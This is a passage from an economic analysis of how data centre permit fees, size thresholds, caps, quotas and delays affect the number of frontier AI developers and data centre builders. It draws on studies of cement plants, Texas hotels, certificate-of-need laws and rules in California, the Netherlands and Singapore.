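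A developer that rents pays for the data centre and its permits through the rent. New York's benchmark of $1 million per megawatt is about 2.6 per cent of $38 million. Suppose compute is a developer's only running cost and amounts to half the highest price any buyer would pay. If the charge applied everywhere, *S* would fall from 900 to about 854 and the fifth firm would still earn 23.7. A charge in one state would reduce *S* by less, because developers can use compute elsewhere.

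These figures suggest that permit fees have little effect on the number of frontier developers. But this may look more certain than it is because the model assumes identical firms. Real developers differ greatly in size and funding, and the weakest may be much closer to dropping out than the average developer.

### When firms compete by spending on quality

In the calculations so far, *F* stays the same however large the market becomes, so a bigger market holds more firms. If *S* quadrupled to 3,600 while *F* stayed at 20, there would be room for twelve firms. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) explains why some large markets don't gain firms in this way as they grow. Where buyers readily switch to better products, and firms can improve their products by spending more on research, a bigger market makes each extra dollar of research worth more. Every firm then spends more,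 and a newcomer has to match them. Sutton called these costs *endogenous sunk costs* because competition among the firms determines their size.

Suppose each firm must spend 2 (in billions of dollars) to enter, and another 2 per cent of *S* to keep its model competitive. At *S* = 900 the fixed cost is 20, and five firms fit as before. At *S* = 3,600 it is 74, and the market still holds only five, because six would earn just 73.5 each. Seven firms would never fit, however large the market, because each would earn 1/64 of *S*, or about 1.6 per cent, and have to spend more than 2 per cent. At *S* = 3,600, a $20 million permit adds 0.02 to the fixed cost of 74, of which 72 is spending to keep up with other firms.

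Sutton's account fits frontier AI if most of the revenue goes to the best models. Marty and Warin lean towards that view. They argue that using ten times as much data or compute can improve a model enough to push developers who can afford it into ever larger training runs. They think the cheaper training methods of the Chinese developer DeepSeek narrowed the gap but did not remove the advantage of scale.

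If buyers are satisfied with a cheap model, research spending will escalate less and the market will support more firms. Ordinary fixed costs, including permits, would then make up a larger share of the cost of entry. This seems more likely for small and specialised models than for the most capable ones, so a permitting rule could reduce the number of small developers without changing the number at the frontier.

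### How a rule can still favour incumbents

The model assumes that every firm pays the same fixed cost, *F*, which isn't true if existing firms are grandfathered. Suppose four firms entered when *F* was 20, and a rule then raises it to 26 for newcomers only. A fifth firm would earn 25 before fixed costs, so it stays out. The four existing firms continue to earn 36 each, or 16 after fixed costs. If the fifth firm had entered, they would have earned 5 each after fixed costs, so the increase, which they don't pay, leaves each of them 11 better off.

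Companies with sites in many states have a further advantage because permit pauses are less likely to stop all their projects. Suppose each state has a one in five chance of pausing permits next year. A company planning one site then has a one in five chance of building nothing. For a company with plans in five states, that chance is about one in 3,000 if the pauses are unrelated. Pauses often follow the same public mood, so the true figure is higher, but the company with one site still takes much more risk.

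Large companies also pay less for the collateral that utilities require, and less per site for permit lawyers. A legal team that costs $5 million a year adds $250,000 per site for a company with 20 sites and $5 million for a company with one.

An established company may even gain from a rule that raises its own costs. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that this happens when the market price rises by more than the company's own average cost. Suppose an established data centre company and a newcomer each make $4 on a unit of computing, and a rule adds $1 per unit to the established company's costs and $3 to the newcomer's. With two firms in the model above, the price rises by a third of the combined cost increase, or $1.33. The established company then makes $4.33 per unit and sells 8 per cent more, while the newcomer makes $2.33 and sells 42 per cent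 less.

A company could pursue such an advantage by lobbying to require studies that it has already completed, or by objecting at a rival's permit hearing. Its support for a strict rule is weak evidence of this motive, since it may prefer a predictable rule to a ban. The split of the costs is better evidence, because established companies may profit from a rule that costs newcomers much more per megawatt than it costs them, whatever their reasons for supporting it.

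### Renting instead of building

A newcomer that can't build a data centre may be able to rent one, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Renting turns a large sunk cost into a running cost, so a rule that deters many firms from building data centres may barely affect how many enter the market as AI developers.

Firms can rent only while someone has capacity to let. During a pause in permits, the existing buildings fill up, and tenants with long leases, such as Oracle with its 15-year lease at Abilene, keep their space. The landlord may also be a competitor. Marciniak notes that a cloud company can reserve scarce chips for itself and build its own model into software that customers already use. Marty and Warin call such an input a quasi-essential facility, meaning that a rival can operate without it but will offer customers a less attractive service.

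A landlord that owes its utility a minimum bill will probably want a long lease and a guarantor, so a firm with weak credit faces the same obstacle whether it rents or builds. Large training runs also tend to need many chips close together, so spare capacity at ten small sites may not replace one large site. Whether renting will keep entry open under a particular rule depends partly on how much suitable capacity is available to rent and whether its owners train competing models.

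### Cement plants after 1990

No one has measured how a data centre permit changes the number of AI firms. Older industries with long permit records offer indirect evidence, and one of the most detailed studies is of cement. The 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act required existing cement plants to obtain operating permits and companies building new plants to pay for additional studies of air and water. *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan, 2012) reports industry estimates that those studies added $5–10 million to the cost of a new plant. A plant that makes 1.5 million tons a year costs about $350 million, so the studies added 1.4 to 2.9 per cent. That is close to the 2 per cent that $20 million of studies adds to the cost of a landlord's 100 MW data centre.

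Ryan's data, from 1980 to 1999, include 15 entries before 1990 and four afterwards. Ryan built a model in which companies decide whether to enter, leave or change capacity, and estimated the costs that would make their actual choices sensible. The average estimated cost of entry rose by 22 per cent, from about $183 million to $223 million, while the cost of adding capacity barely changed.

The rise of about $40 million is at least four times what the studies cost. Delay, local opposition and the risk of refusal may account for the rest. Something unrelated to permits could also have contributed. Ryan can't rule this out, because the analysis compares the years before and after 1990 and has no group of plants that the law did not affect. Exits also fell, from 51 to six, so newcomers had fewer departing producers to replace. The estimate has a standard error of $21 million, which makes the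 data consistent with an increase of about $2 million to $85 million.

Ryan simulated a mature regional market with two existing companies and two possible entrants. When the entry cost rises by 22 per cent, the average number of companies falls from about 3.6 to 3.3, prices rise by between 1 and 2 per cent, and the largest existing company gains $33 million. The square-root shortcut gives a fall to 3.2 for the same increase, which suggests that it is a fair substitute when there is no time to build a full model. In a market with no existing companies, average profits fall because every company has to pay the higher entry cost.

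The cement market resembles the market for data centre sites more than the market for AI models. Cement is heavy and cheap, so a plant sells mostly within 200 miles, and a region that loses a plant can't easily replace its output from farther away. But an AI developer can train its model on chips in another state. Ryan also assumes steady demand, while demand for compute is growing fast. Growth in *S* can make room for new firms even as *F* rises.

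### Hotels in Texas

The cement example shows a change over time, whereas Suzuki (2010), in *Land Use Regulation as a Barrier to Entry*, compared places. He used tax records from 1990 to 2005 for six hotel chains in 40 Texas counties, and measured the strictness of land use rules mainly by how many local bodies must approve a project that needs no rezoning. Where this measure was one standard deviation higher, the cost of entry was 10 per cent higher and the cost of running a hotel was 8 per cent higher.

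Suzuki simulated a medium-sized county with two hotel chains. Each time the rules became one standard deviation stricter, the average number of hotels fell by about 15 per cent, from 2.3 to 2.0 and then to 1.7. Revenue per room, a rough guide to prices, rose by 5 to 6 per cent. Unlike the established cement companies, the hotel chains lost money overall, partly because their running costs also rose. The published version, Suzuki (2013), reports that chains enter strict markets less often, but still do so because they expect fewer rivals there.

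The running costs deserve as much attention as the entry cost. For Best Western, one of the chains, the first step raises the cost of opening a hotel by $370,000 and the cost of running it by about $9,700 a quarter. At the discount rate Suzuki uses, the quarterly costs also have a present value of about $370,000. For a data centre, yearly reports, inspections and contributions could likewise matter as much as the application fee.

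Suzuki's results depend on how he measures strictness. A broader index of land-use rules showed no clear effect on entry costs, and neither did the average wait for a building permit. The survey behind these measures was about housing, and strict counties may differ from lenient ones in other ways. Suzuki also left out counties with fewer than four hotel openings and closures, where high entry costs may have deterred the most firms.

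Hotel chains, like hyperscalers, choose among counties and need local approval for expensive buildings. But hotels have to be where their guests are, so a chain can't serve one county from another. The effect on hotels is therefore probably larger than the effect on data centres that train models. Data centres that must respond to users quickly have less choice of location, and may be more like hotels.

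### Hospitals and certificates of need

In 35 US states and the District of Columbia, some healthcare providers need a *certificate of need* before they can open a facility or buy costly equipment. The state can refuse if it thinks existing providers are enough, so the requirement is more restrictive than a fee and closer to a moratorium with exceptions.

Pennsylvania repealed its law in December 1996, when 43 of its hospitals offered heart-bypass surgery. By 2003, 23 more had started offering it and a few had stopped, which brought the total to 63. New York and New Jersey had kept their laws, so Cutler and colleagues used them to estimate how much growth would have occurred without the repeal. They attribute between 10 and 16 of the 23 entries to the repeal. Setting up a programme cost about $13 million, and the hospitals that did so had an average net income of $3.5 million a year. They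 entered despite this expense, so the fixed cost alone had not kept them out.

The number of operations stayed roughly flat for several years, so the newcomers mostly took patients from existing programmes. More of the operations went to better surgeons, and the lives saved were worth about as much as the newcomers' set-up costs. Cutler and colleagues conclude that the extra entry left society about as well off as before. The free-entry model would suggest a worse result when firms mainly take business from each other.

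They also argue that opening a market attracts fewer entrants when an essential input is scarce, because newcomers bid up its price. In their study, the scarce input was skilled surgeons. For AI companies, it may be chips or electricity. If chip makers have sold all they can produce, ending a moratorium may add few new firms.

A single state's repeal is limited evidence, but *What are the Impacts of Certificate-of-Need Laws?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), a review of the wider literature, finds that the laws reduce the number of competing facilities in most cases. It finds little evidence that they raise prices or hospital profits, and offers two possible reasons: hospitals negotiate prices with insurers or accept what the government pays, and the laws also stop existing hospitals from expanding. The Kentucky Hospital Association funded the review, so the finding on prices deserves more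 caution than the finding on entry, which would not obviously suit hospitals.

Their account of the application process also shows that competitors can raise each other's costs by opposing applications. All but six of the 38 states they examine let outsiders intervene in an application. Among applications that needed a full review in Kentucky between 2019 and 2023, the state refused 57 per cent of those that someone opposed and 16 per cent of those that nobody opposed. The average decision took 10.2 months with opposition and 5.4 months without. Opponents may target weak applications, so these gaps may overstate the effect of opposition. Existing providers submitted about three quarters of all applications, and most of theirs qualified for a shorter review in which competitors can't object.

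Many data centre permits also involve public hearings, where a rival can object alongside local residents. In most states that is the only similarity, because the authorities judge noise, water and power supply, and don't consider whether the market needs another data centre. A capacity quota would bring them closer to considering that.

### What the example rule does to entry

The example rule's $20 million review is too small to have much effect on the number of frontier developers. If a developer's fixed cost is near $20 billion, the review has about a 0.3 per cent chance of removing a firm, and the option to rent or build in another state lowers that further. The review is more likely to reduce the number of builders in the state. If a builder's other unrecoverable costs are $100 million, the review raises them by a fifth, and a market with room for ten builders then has room for about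 nine. The one-year wait could increase the loss, as could the per-megawatt charge if builders can't pass it on in rent. Existing sites are unaffected, so the loss would occur only as newcomers stayed out or builders that left weren't replaced. On CleanSpark's figures, the exemption for earlier applicants is worth 10 to 12 per cent of the construction cost of a 100 MW site. Any estimate of who will build under the rule should therefore start from the list of applications that were complete when it took effect.

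## Estimating what size thresholds and caps do

A fixed approval cost gives large projects an advantage, and a government may respond by reviewing them more strictly or limiting their size. These rules can help small firms, but they can also make little difference to large ones or keep newcomers out. The effect depends on whether the rule applies to the capacity of a single site, a whole firm, or the entire jurisdiction.

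### Four kinds of limit

A limit *binds* a firm if it stops the firm from doing what it would otherwise do. Suppose in one state a large firm wants 1,000 MW, a second wants 300 MW and two small firms want 100 MW each.

| Limit | Example | Which firms it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | Stricter review for any site of 200 MW or more | The two larger firms pay more or split their projects, but both can still build |
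| Cap per site | No site above 200 MW | The two larger firms need more sites, but can still reach their totals |
| Cap per firm | No firm may have more than 300 MW in the state | Only the 1,000 MW firm |
| Capacity quota | The state approves 500 MW in all | Any firm that gets less than it asked for, large or small |

A size limit has no effect if it is larger than anything anyone wants to build. New York's 50 MW line and Texas's 75 MW line are thresholds, so neither sets a maximum size.

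Of the four, only the cap per firm limits concentration directly. Without it, the large firm has two thirds of the state's 1,500 MW and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is about 4,930. With it, the two larger firms have 300 MW each and the index falls to 3,125, because the state has 700 MW less capacity. The small firms have gained no capacity so far, although customers who would have used the missing 700 MW may now turn to them.

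Officials setting a cap per firm must also decide whether it applies to the owners of data centres or to their users. If it applied to owners, a developer that rents capacity, as Anthropic does, could use more than the cap allows by renting from several owners. If it applied to users, officials would need to see private leases and track chips as they change tenants.

### How a site cap changes approval costs

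Suppose approval costs $20 million per site, whatever the size of the site. The table shows what three firms pay per megawatt.

| Capacity the firm needs | No cap | 100 MW site cap | 50 MW site cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | $0.02 million (1 site) | $0.2 million (10 sites) | $0.4 million (20 sites) |
| 100 MW | $0.2 million (1 site) | $0.2 million (1 site) | $0.4 million (2 sites) |
| 25 MW | $0.8 million (1 site) | $0.8 million (1 site) | $0.8 million (1 site) |

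A 50 MW cap removes the 1,000 MW firm's advantage over the 100 MW firm, but it raises the larger firm's total cost from $20 million to $400 million and the smaller firm's from $20 million to $40 million. A 100 MW cap removes the same advantage without raising the 100 MW firm's costs. Neither cap lets the 25 MW firm catch up fully, because it still pays a full approval cost for its one small site.

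The large firm may regain part of its advantage by reusing its studies. If each application after the first costs only $10 million, then under the 50 MW cap the large firm pays $0.21 million per megawatt and the 100 MW firm pays $0.30 million. The cap also makes large firms give up other savings, such as sharing one substation or one construction crew across a campus. Those losses could easily exceed their approval costs, which at $0.4 million per megawatt are 3 or 4 per cent of CleanSpark's construction cost.

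### Why a site cap need not limit a training run

A firm that needs 1,000 MW to serve users can easily divide the work among twenty sites, since different sites can answer different users. Training one model is harder to divide because the chips process a batch of data, calculate how to adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output), and combine their adjustments before starting the next batch. When developers train across several sites, they usually keep a full copy of the model at each site and send only the adjustments between sites.

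The time this takes depends mainly on the network. Suppose twenty 50 MW sites train a model with one trillion parameters, and the adjustment to each parameter takes up two bytes. A full set of adjustments is then 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. With a common method of combining the sets, each site sends about 1.9 times that amount, roughly 30 terabits, which takes 3 seconds over a connection of 10 terabits per second. If the chips work for 20 seconds on each batch and then wait for the network, training takes 15 per cent longer than it would without the wait. With a connection of 1 terabit per second, it takes two and a half times as long.

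Engineers can reduce the wait by sending adjustments while the chips work on the next batch, or by combining adjustments less often. If the sites combine them once every 100 batches, even the slower connection adds only 1.5 per cent to the training time. But the copies of the model diverge between these updates, so the model may learn less from the same amount of computing.

Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested such methods in *Streaming DiLoCo with Overlapping Communication* (2025). They reduced the network capacity needed by a factor of about 100 and got models of similar quality. Those models had billions of parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest ones. But Google already trains leading models in several data centres at once, with the chips combining their adjustments at every step, according to its *Gemini 2.5* report (2025).

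Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) concluded that a developer could spread a 10,000 MW training run over sites thousands of kilometres apart. Epoch AI also expected developers to build campuses of several thousand megawatts first, which suggests that a single site is easier where the rules allow it.

Firms that already have many sites and private fibre connections between them can respond to a cap most easily. Suppose the software and engineers for multi-site training cost $50 million, whatever the scale. This adds $0.05 million per megawatt for a firm with 1,000 MW and $0.5 million per megawatt for a firm with 100 MW. The $0.45 million difference exceeds the $0.18 million advantage in approval costs that the cap removed. A site cap could therefore favour hyperscalers in training, even though it equalises what firms pay for permits.

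Smaller developers have some ways around this, such as renting linked sites from a hyperscaler or using methods that need less communication. The start-up Prime Intellect trained its *INTELLECT-2* model (2025) partly on computers supplied by contributors around the world. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores, and the attempts can run on separate computers. The model had 32 billion parameters, which was small by frontier standards.

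The effect of a threshold or cap also depends on how the rule defines a site. If twenty 50 MW buildings on neighbouring plots count as twenty sites, the developer can connect them with short cables and lose almost nothing. An authority can prevent this by adding up the capacity of nearby sites, as New York's grid operator has proposed.

### California's 100 MW line

California has no size limit for data centres, but it licenses power plants. Diesel generators with a combined capacity of 50 MW or more count as a power plant, even if a data centre uses them only during power cuts. According to the California Energy Commission's *Data Centers*, the commission can exempt plants of between 50 and 100 MW if they would do no substantial harm to the environment or energy resources. The builder then applies for local permits instead of the full state licence.

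This indirectly limits the data centre's size. Builders match backup power to computing power one for one, according to the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications' *Certification of thermal powerplants* (2024), so a data centre that needs much more than 100 MW of backup can't use the exemption.

Builders have proposed data centres just below the 100 MW threshold. The commission lists exempted projects of 99, 98 and 96 MW, and a 2026 application for 99 MW in Kern County. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Data Centers in California* (2026) counts 19 data centres between 50 and 100 MW that have applied, with an average peak demand of 92 MW. An even spread over that range would average about 75 MW. No existing data centre in the state uses more than 100 MW, and the group thinks the exemption is part of the reason. The group opposed a bill to raise the threshold,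 but the commission's listings support its explanation.

An even better test would look at the same builders' projects in states without such a threshold. Local demand, land prices and grid capacity around Silicon Valley could also keep projects below 100 MW, though they would not explain why so many stop at 96 to 99 MW.

There is less evidence that builders respond to the lower threshold, 50 MW. Most of California's few hundred data centres need less than 50 MW, but small data centres are common everywhere. A cluster at 48 or 49 MW would be evidence that builders were avoiding the threshold.

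Builders can also respond to size thresholds by planning around how officials measure capacity. Equinix, which rents data centre space to other companies, planned 39 generators in San Jose, rated at 118.5 MW in total. The California Energy Commission counted no more than 99 MW, because some were spares and the full set could not deliver more than that at once.

Industry groups have tried to raise the 100 MW threshold. A 2024 bill, supported by Microsoft, would have raised it to 200 MW for data centre backup power. Capital & Main's *As California AI Data Centers Grow, So Does Dirty Energy* reports that the proposal was later reduced to 150 MW and never reached a floor vote. Support for the bill suggests that some companies wanted to build above 100 MW.

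### The Dutch rule and its two tests

The Netherlands bans new hyperscale data centres except at locations in two municipalities, Het Hogeland and Hollands Kroon. Under the decree in the official gazette (Staatsblad, 2023), a data centre counts as hyperscale only if it has both more than 10 hectares of built floor area and a grid connection of 70 MW or more. A temporary ban on the same terms began in February 2022.

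The ban applies only to sites that meet both tests, so a developer can avoid it by building upwards on less land. One developer is planning three 85-metre towers in Amsterdam, with a combined connection of 99 MW on 2.2 hectares. Microsoft will use all of the space. At that density, a site of just under 10 hectares could have about 450 MW and still fall outside the ban.

The three towers are poor evidence that the ban changed what companies build. In the parliamentary debate recorded in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen Grinwis*, the MP Pieter Grinwis called the division into towers a trick. The housing minister replied that the developer had applied for its building permit in 2019 and received it in 2020, before the ban existed. Her successor confirmed in *Vragen van de leden Kostić en Teunissen* (Kostić, Teunissen and Boekholt-O'Sullivan, 2026) that the project would not fall under the ban even if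 the developer applied today. The division makes no difference because all three towers together are well under 10 hectares.

MPs have proposed closing this gap. Grinwis suggested applying the ban to any site that meets either test. In November 2026, *Motie van het lid Beckerman over ook kleinere datacenters* (Beckerman, 2026) proposed including smaller data centres and combinations of them.

Exempting the two municipalities helps particular companies. Microsoft and Google were already active in those regions, according to IO+'s *Experts warn* (2025). A Google subsidiary has since acquired 50 hectares in Hollands Kroon for another hyperscale data centre, according to Commissie mer, the Dutch commission for environmental assessment. A newcomer can also apply there, but it has to compete for land and power with companies that already know the area. Elsewhere in the country, the number of smaller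 data centres is still growing, mostly around existing clusters.

### French firms with 49 employees

The best-known measurement of a size threshold's effects comes from France, where many labour rules, including a duty to set up a works council, begin when a firm has 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a cluster just below 50 employees and a sharp drop in the number of firms at 50. From the size of the cluster and the gap above it, they estimated that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour.

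They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 0.9 per cent if wages could fall freely. Most of the estimated loss therefore depends on how wages adjust, so it is a poor guide to the effects on data centres, which employ few people. Some firms may also have reported fewer employees than they had, in which case fewer firms stayed small than the cluster suggests.

With a list of project sizes, researchers could apply this method to data centres by comparing the number of projects just below a threshold with the number expected from sizes farther away. But the French limit applies to the whole company, so a firm can't avoid it by opening a second office, whereas a data centre company facing a per-site threshold can keep growing by adding sites. A cluster of 49 MW projects would therefore show that builders changed their designs, but not that they built less in total.

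### Singapore's quota

Singapore went beyond a size threshold and rationed new capacity because land and power are scarce. It paused new data centres in 2019. Companies with earlier authorisations could still build, according to DCD's *Singapore selects Equinix, Microsoft, AirTrunk, and GDS for 80MW data center trial*. The government then reopened the market through two competitions.

| | Pilot call | Second call |
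|---|---|---|
| Opened | July 2022 | December 2025 |
| Capacity offered | 60 MW in the original plan | At least 200 MW |
| Proposals | More than 20 | More than 20 |
| Capacity awarded | About 80 MW, July 2023 | 200 MW, August 2026 |
| Winners | Equinix, GDS, Microsoft, and AirTrunk with ByteDance | Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel Data Centres and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres, with 50 MW each |

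The government changed the terms of the pilot as it went along. It first proposed approving at most three projects of 10 to 30 MW each, according to Global Compliance News' *Singapore pilot call for application to build green data centres* (2022). Applicants could later ask for up to 60 MW, and the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot Data Centre* (2023) attributes the larger final award to the quality of the proposals.

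Officials scored proposals on energy use, international connections and benefits to the economy. The second call was stricter about energy. According to Mallesons' *Singapore Launches 200MW Data Centre Call for Application (DC-CFA2)*, at least half of a site's power had to come from approved green sources, and the whole site could use at most 1.25 times as much power as its computing equipment, down from 1.3 in the pilot. The Singapore Economic Development Board's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of second data centre* (2026) also credits the winners with research partnerships in Singapore and computing capacity for AI.

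Established companies did well under these criteria. Before the pilot results, an analyst quoted in DCD's *Dissecting Singapore's pilot for green data centers* said the emphasis on connections appeared to favour operators such as Equinix and Digital Realty. Equinix won in both rounds and Digital Realty in the second. The Star's *Singapore allocates 200MW of new data centre capacity to four operators* (2026) notes that all four winners of the second round already ran several data centres in Singapore. They may have had the best proposals, and we cannot tell how newcomers fared without a list of the losers.

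More than 20 proposals competed for four places each time, so the limit on places kept most of them out, rather than the cost of applying and building. The number of awards the government chose to make also determined how concentrated the new capacity was. Four awards of 50 MW give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,500. The same 200 MW quota would have given 1,000 if split into ten equal awards, and 10,000 as a single award.

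These figures describe the companies that run the buildings. The four winners of the second round mainly rent space to others, so several AI developers could share one building. But tenants have little bargaining power, because less than 2 per cent of capacity in Singapore was vacant, according to Mallesons. The quota is also small for frontier training, because the whole second round amounts to less than a fifth of the computing power at New Carlisle.

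### Ways to share out a quota

A government that sets a quota has to decide who gets it. Scoring, as in Singapore, is one of four common methods.

| Method | Who has the advantage | How a newcomer can get capacity |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Firms with land, studies and a legal team ready | Apply before the others |
| Auction | Firms with cheap capital, or profits to protect from new rivals | Outbid them |
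| Scoring | Firms that fit the criteria | Offer something the criteria reward |
| Grandfathering | Firms that already have capacity or permits | Buy or rent from them |

First come, first served is simple and leaves officials little room for favouritism, but it encourages companies to apply for capacity they may never use. An early place in the queue can also stay valuable for years. According to Kostić and colleagues, the Amsterdam developer had contracted for grid capacity before the grid operator declared a shortage, and it still holds that capacity. Since April 2024, new requests from housing projects have had priority on congested parts of the Dutch grid, while commercial data centres have none, so a newcomer with an identical project would now have to wait.

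An auction gives capacity to the highest bidder, which is efficient if that bidder would also make the best use of it. But an established company may bid high to keep a rival out. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery described this incentive in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982). In the free-entry model with *S* = 900, a monopolist earns 225, and each of two competing firms earns 100. The monopolist would therefore pay up to 125 for the only remaining permit, while the newcomer would pay at most 100.

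With four established firms, the incentive to block entry is weaker. Each earns 36 now and would earn 25 if a fifth entered, so each would pay up to 11 to keep it out. The newcomer could pay up to 25 minus its fixed cost, so it can outbid any one of them if that cost is below 14. Each established firm would also prefer another to pay. An auction is therefore most likely to increase concentration where there are only one or two established firms.

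The government can limit how much one bidder wins, or set some capacity aside. Britain reserved one of five licences for a newcomer in its 2000 auction of mobile phone spectrum, as Ken Binmore and Paul Klemperer describe in *The Biggest Auction Ever* (2002).

Scoring can favour established firms by awarding points for a local track record, or newcomers by awarding points for new entry. Applicants must also pay to prepare a proposal, and most do not recover the cost. Officials have more discretion than in an auction, so outsiders need to see the weights and scores to judge whether the result was fair.

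Grandfathering protects companies that have already invested, and it tends to keep market shares fixed. If four firms have 250 MW each when a state sets a quota of 1,000 MW, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index stays at 2,500 until one of them sells. If permits can't be sold, a newcomer has to rent capacity from a competitor or wait for one to close.

### The example rule's 50 MW line

The example rule has a threshold at 50 MW but no cap or quota, so it doesn't stop anyone from building a large site. It gives developers a strong reason to stay at 49 MW, where they avoid both the charges and the one-year wait. Suppose a site earns $2 million per megawatt after construction costs but before the rule's charges. An 80 MW site would make $160 million and owe $100 million, leaving $60 million. A 49 MW site would make $98 million and owe nothing. On these figures, any project planned at 50 to about 118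 MW is more profitable at 49 MW. A developer that wants 1,000 MW could avoid $1.02 billion in charges by splitting it into 21 smaller sites, which is worthwhile if the extra land, substations and fibre cost less than about $49 million per site. Because the rule counts each site separately, a firm with the money and expertise to run 21 linked sites could avoid the charges and the wait, while a firm that can only manage one 100 MW site would have to pay the charges or build a smaller site.

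## Checking whether investment falls, waits or moves

If a new rule makes permits more expensive or slower to get, a developer can shrink or cancel a project, delay it, move it elsewhere, or hurry to start before the rule takes effect.

| Response | Investment in the state | Investment in the country |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel | Falls | Falls, unless another developer meets the demand |
| Wait | Falls now, recovers later | Falls now, recovers later |
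| Move | Falls | Changes little |
| Build early | Rises before the rule, then falls | Changes little over the whole period |

Researchers who study one state for a few months after a rule takes effect will see investment fall in all four cases. To tell the cases apart, they need investment figures for other states and for the years before and after the rule took effect.

### Why an unclear end date makes developers wait

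A developer that postpones a sunk cost can learn more before it commits the money, a benefit economists call the *value of waiting*. Suppose a developer needs a year and $100 million, all of it sunk, to prepare a site that will be worth $154 million once it is ready and has its permit. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, that $154 million is worth $140 million today, so the project makes a profit of $40 million.

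A known fee of $22 million reduces the profit to $18 million. The developer still starts at once, because the same profit a year later would be worth only $16 million today.

Now suppose that instead of charging a fee, the state pauses permits. The pause is equally likely to last one year or five, and the state will announce which in a year. The developer can prepare the site during the pause. The table shows the developer's profit in today's money.

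| Choice | Pause lasts one year | Pause lasts five years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend the $100 million now | $40 million | –$4 million | $18 million |
| Wait for the announcement | $36 million | $27 million | $32 million |

Spending now gives the same average profit as the project with the fee, but waiting gives $14 million more, so the developer waits. If the pause lasts only a year, the site is ready a year later than it could have been. If the state had promised a one-year pause from the start, the developer would have used that year to prepare.

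Developers in Texas face this kind of choice because the state's halt lasts until the grid operator finishes an audit. New York announced a pause of up to a year, so developers there face less uncertainty about when they can build, although the review could run longer. Waiting is less attractive if a developer can resell what it buys, or if a competitor might take its tenant in the meantime.

### What a year of delay costs

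Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimated the cost of delay in detail in *The Compute Coalition*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They modelled a 100 MW data centre that a hyperscaler builds on an empty site and fills with Nvidia chips, and estimated its revenue and its construction, equipment, power, staff and tax costs over 12 years. They assumed that an hour of one chip's time sells for $10 at first and less as newer chips appear, that the chips are busy 70 per cent of the time, and that the owner replaces them every four years. They then added an estimate of what the business would be worth after 12 years and discounted everything at 6 per cent a year, roughly what capital costs a large technology company after inflation.

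On these assumptions the data centre is worth about $10 billion. The table shows how much of that value the owner would lose under various changes.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| Delay of 18 months | $877 million |
| Delay of one year | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Delay of six months | $353 million |
| State removes its tax breaks | $338 million |
| Delay of three months | $178 million |
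| 20% tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60% of it | $172 million |

Electricity costs less than 5 per cent of revenue in the model, so the owner can afford a large rise in its price. But a delay postpones all revenue, which is nearly $200 million a month at full capacity.

The one-year figure is close to what simple discounting gives. At a discount rate of 6 per cent, $10 billion received a year late is worth $9.43 billion today, a loss of $566 million. In the model, then, a delay postpones revenue without reducing it, and the true cost is higher if customers go to a competitor in the meantime. A newcomer that pays 10 per cent for capital would lose about 9 per cent of the project's value to the same delay, compared with under 6 per cent for the hyperscaler.

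The estimate applies to a company that owns both the building and the chips. A landlord with a lease worth $1.5 billion would lose only about $85 million from a year's delay at the same 6 per cent discount rate.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to build data centres faster, but the discounting check supports their estimate of the cost of delay if the $10 billion value is correct. That value is much less certain because it depends on future chip prices. The model also discounts by whole years, so its comparisons between short delays are unreliable. This is why a one-year delay costs less than two six-month delays in the model.

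In the model, stronger demand that raises revenue by 5 per cent adds about 8.5 per cent to the data centre's value, more than a year's delay takes away. Investment can therefore grow while permits become slower, so a rise in national investment doesn't show that permitting rules have no effect.

### Counting blocked projects

The cause of even a single cancellation can be hard to identify. Ehsan (2026), in *Amazon Just Walked Away From a $427 Million Data Center Plan*, reports that Amazon dropped the Virginia project after neighbours fought it. In North Carolina, Natelli Investments withdrew its application for a 250 MW campus. The company blamed zoning changes that had delayed construction, but Rogelberg (2026), in *Data center hate is snowballing*, reports that residents had also protested and petitioned against the campus. Opposition doesn't always stop a project. Fortune (2026) reports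 that construction of a $16 billion data centre in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after residents voted against it.

At least three organisations count such cases across the country: Data Center Watch, Heatmap Pro and Relae. Data Center Watch is a project of 10a Labs, which S&P Global (2026) describes as an AI security firm, and Heatmap Pro is Heatmap News's market intelligence service. Both sell information about local opposition, so they benefit commercially if developers think the risk is high. Relae's count appears in *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026).

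| Organisation | Period | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or stalled | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | Cancelled | 25 | Not given; 4,700 MW |
| Heatmap Pro | January–September 2026 | Cancelled | Not given | $260 billion |
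| Relae | July–September 2026 | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

The figures for early 2026 come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). The figures for the spring come from Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). Heatmap Pro's figures appear in Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) and Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

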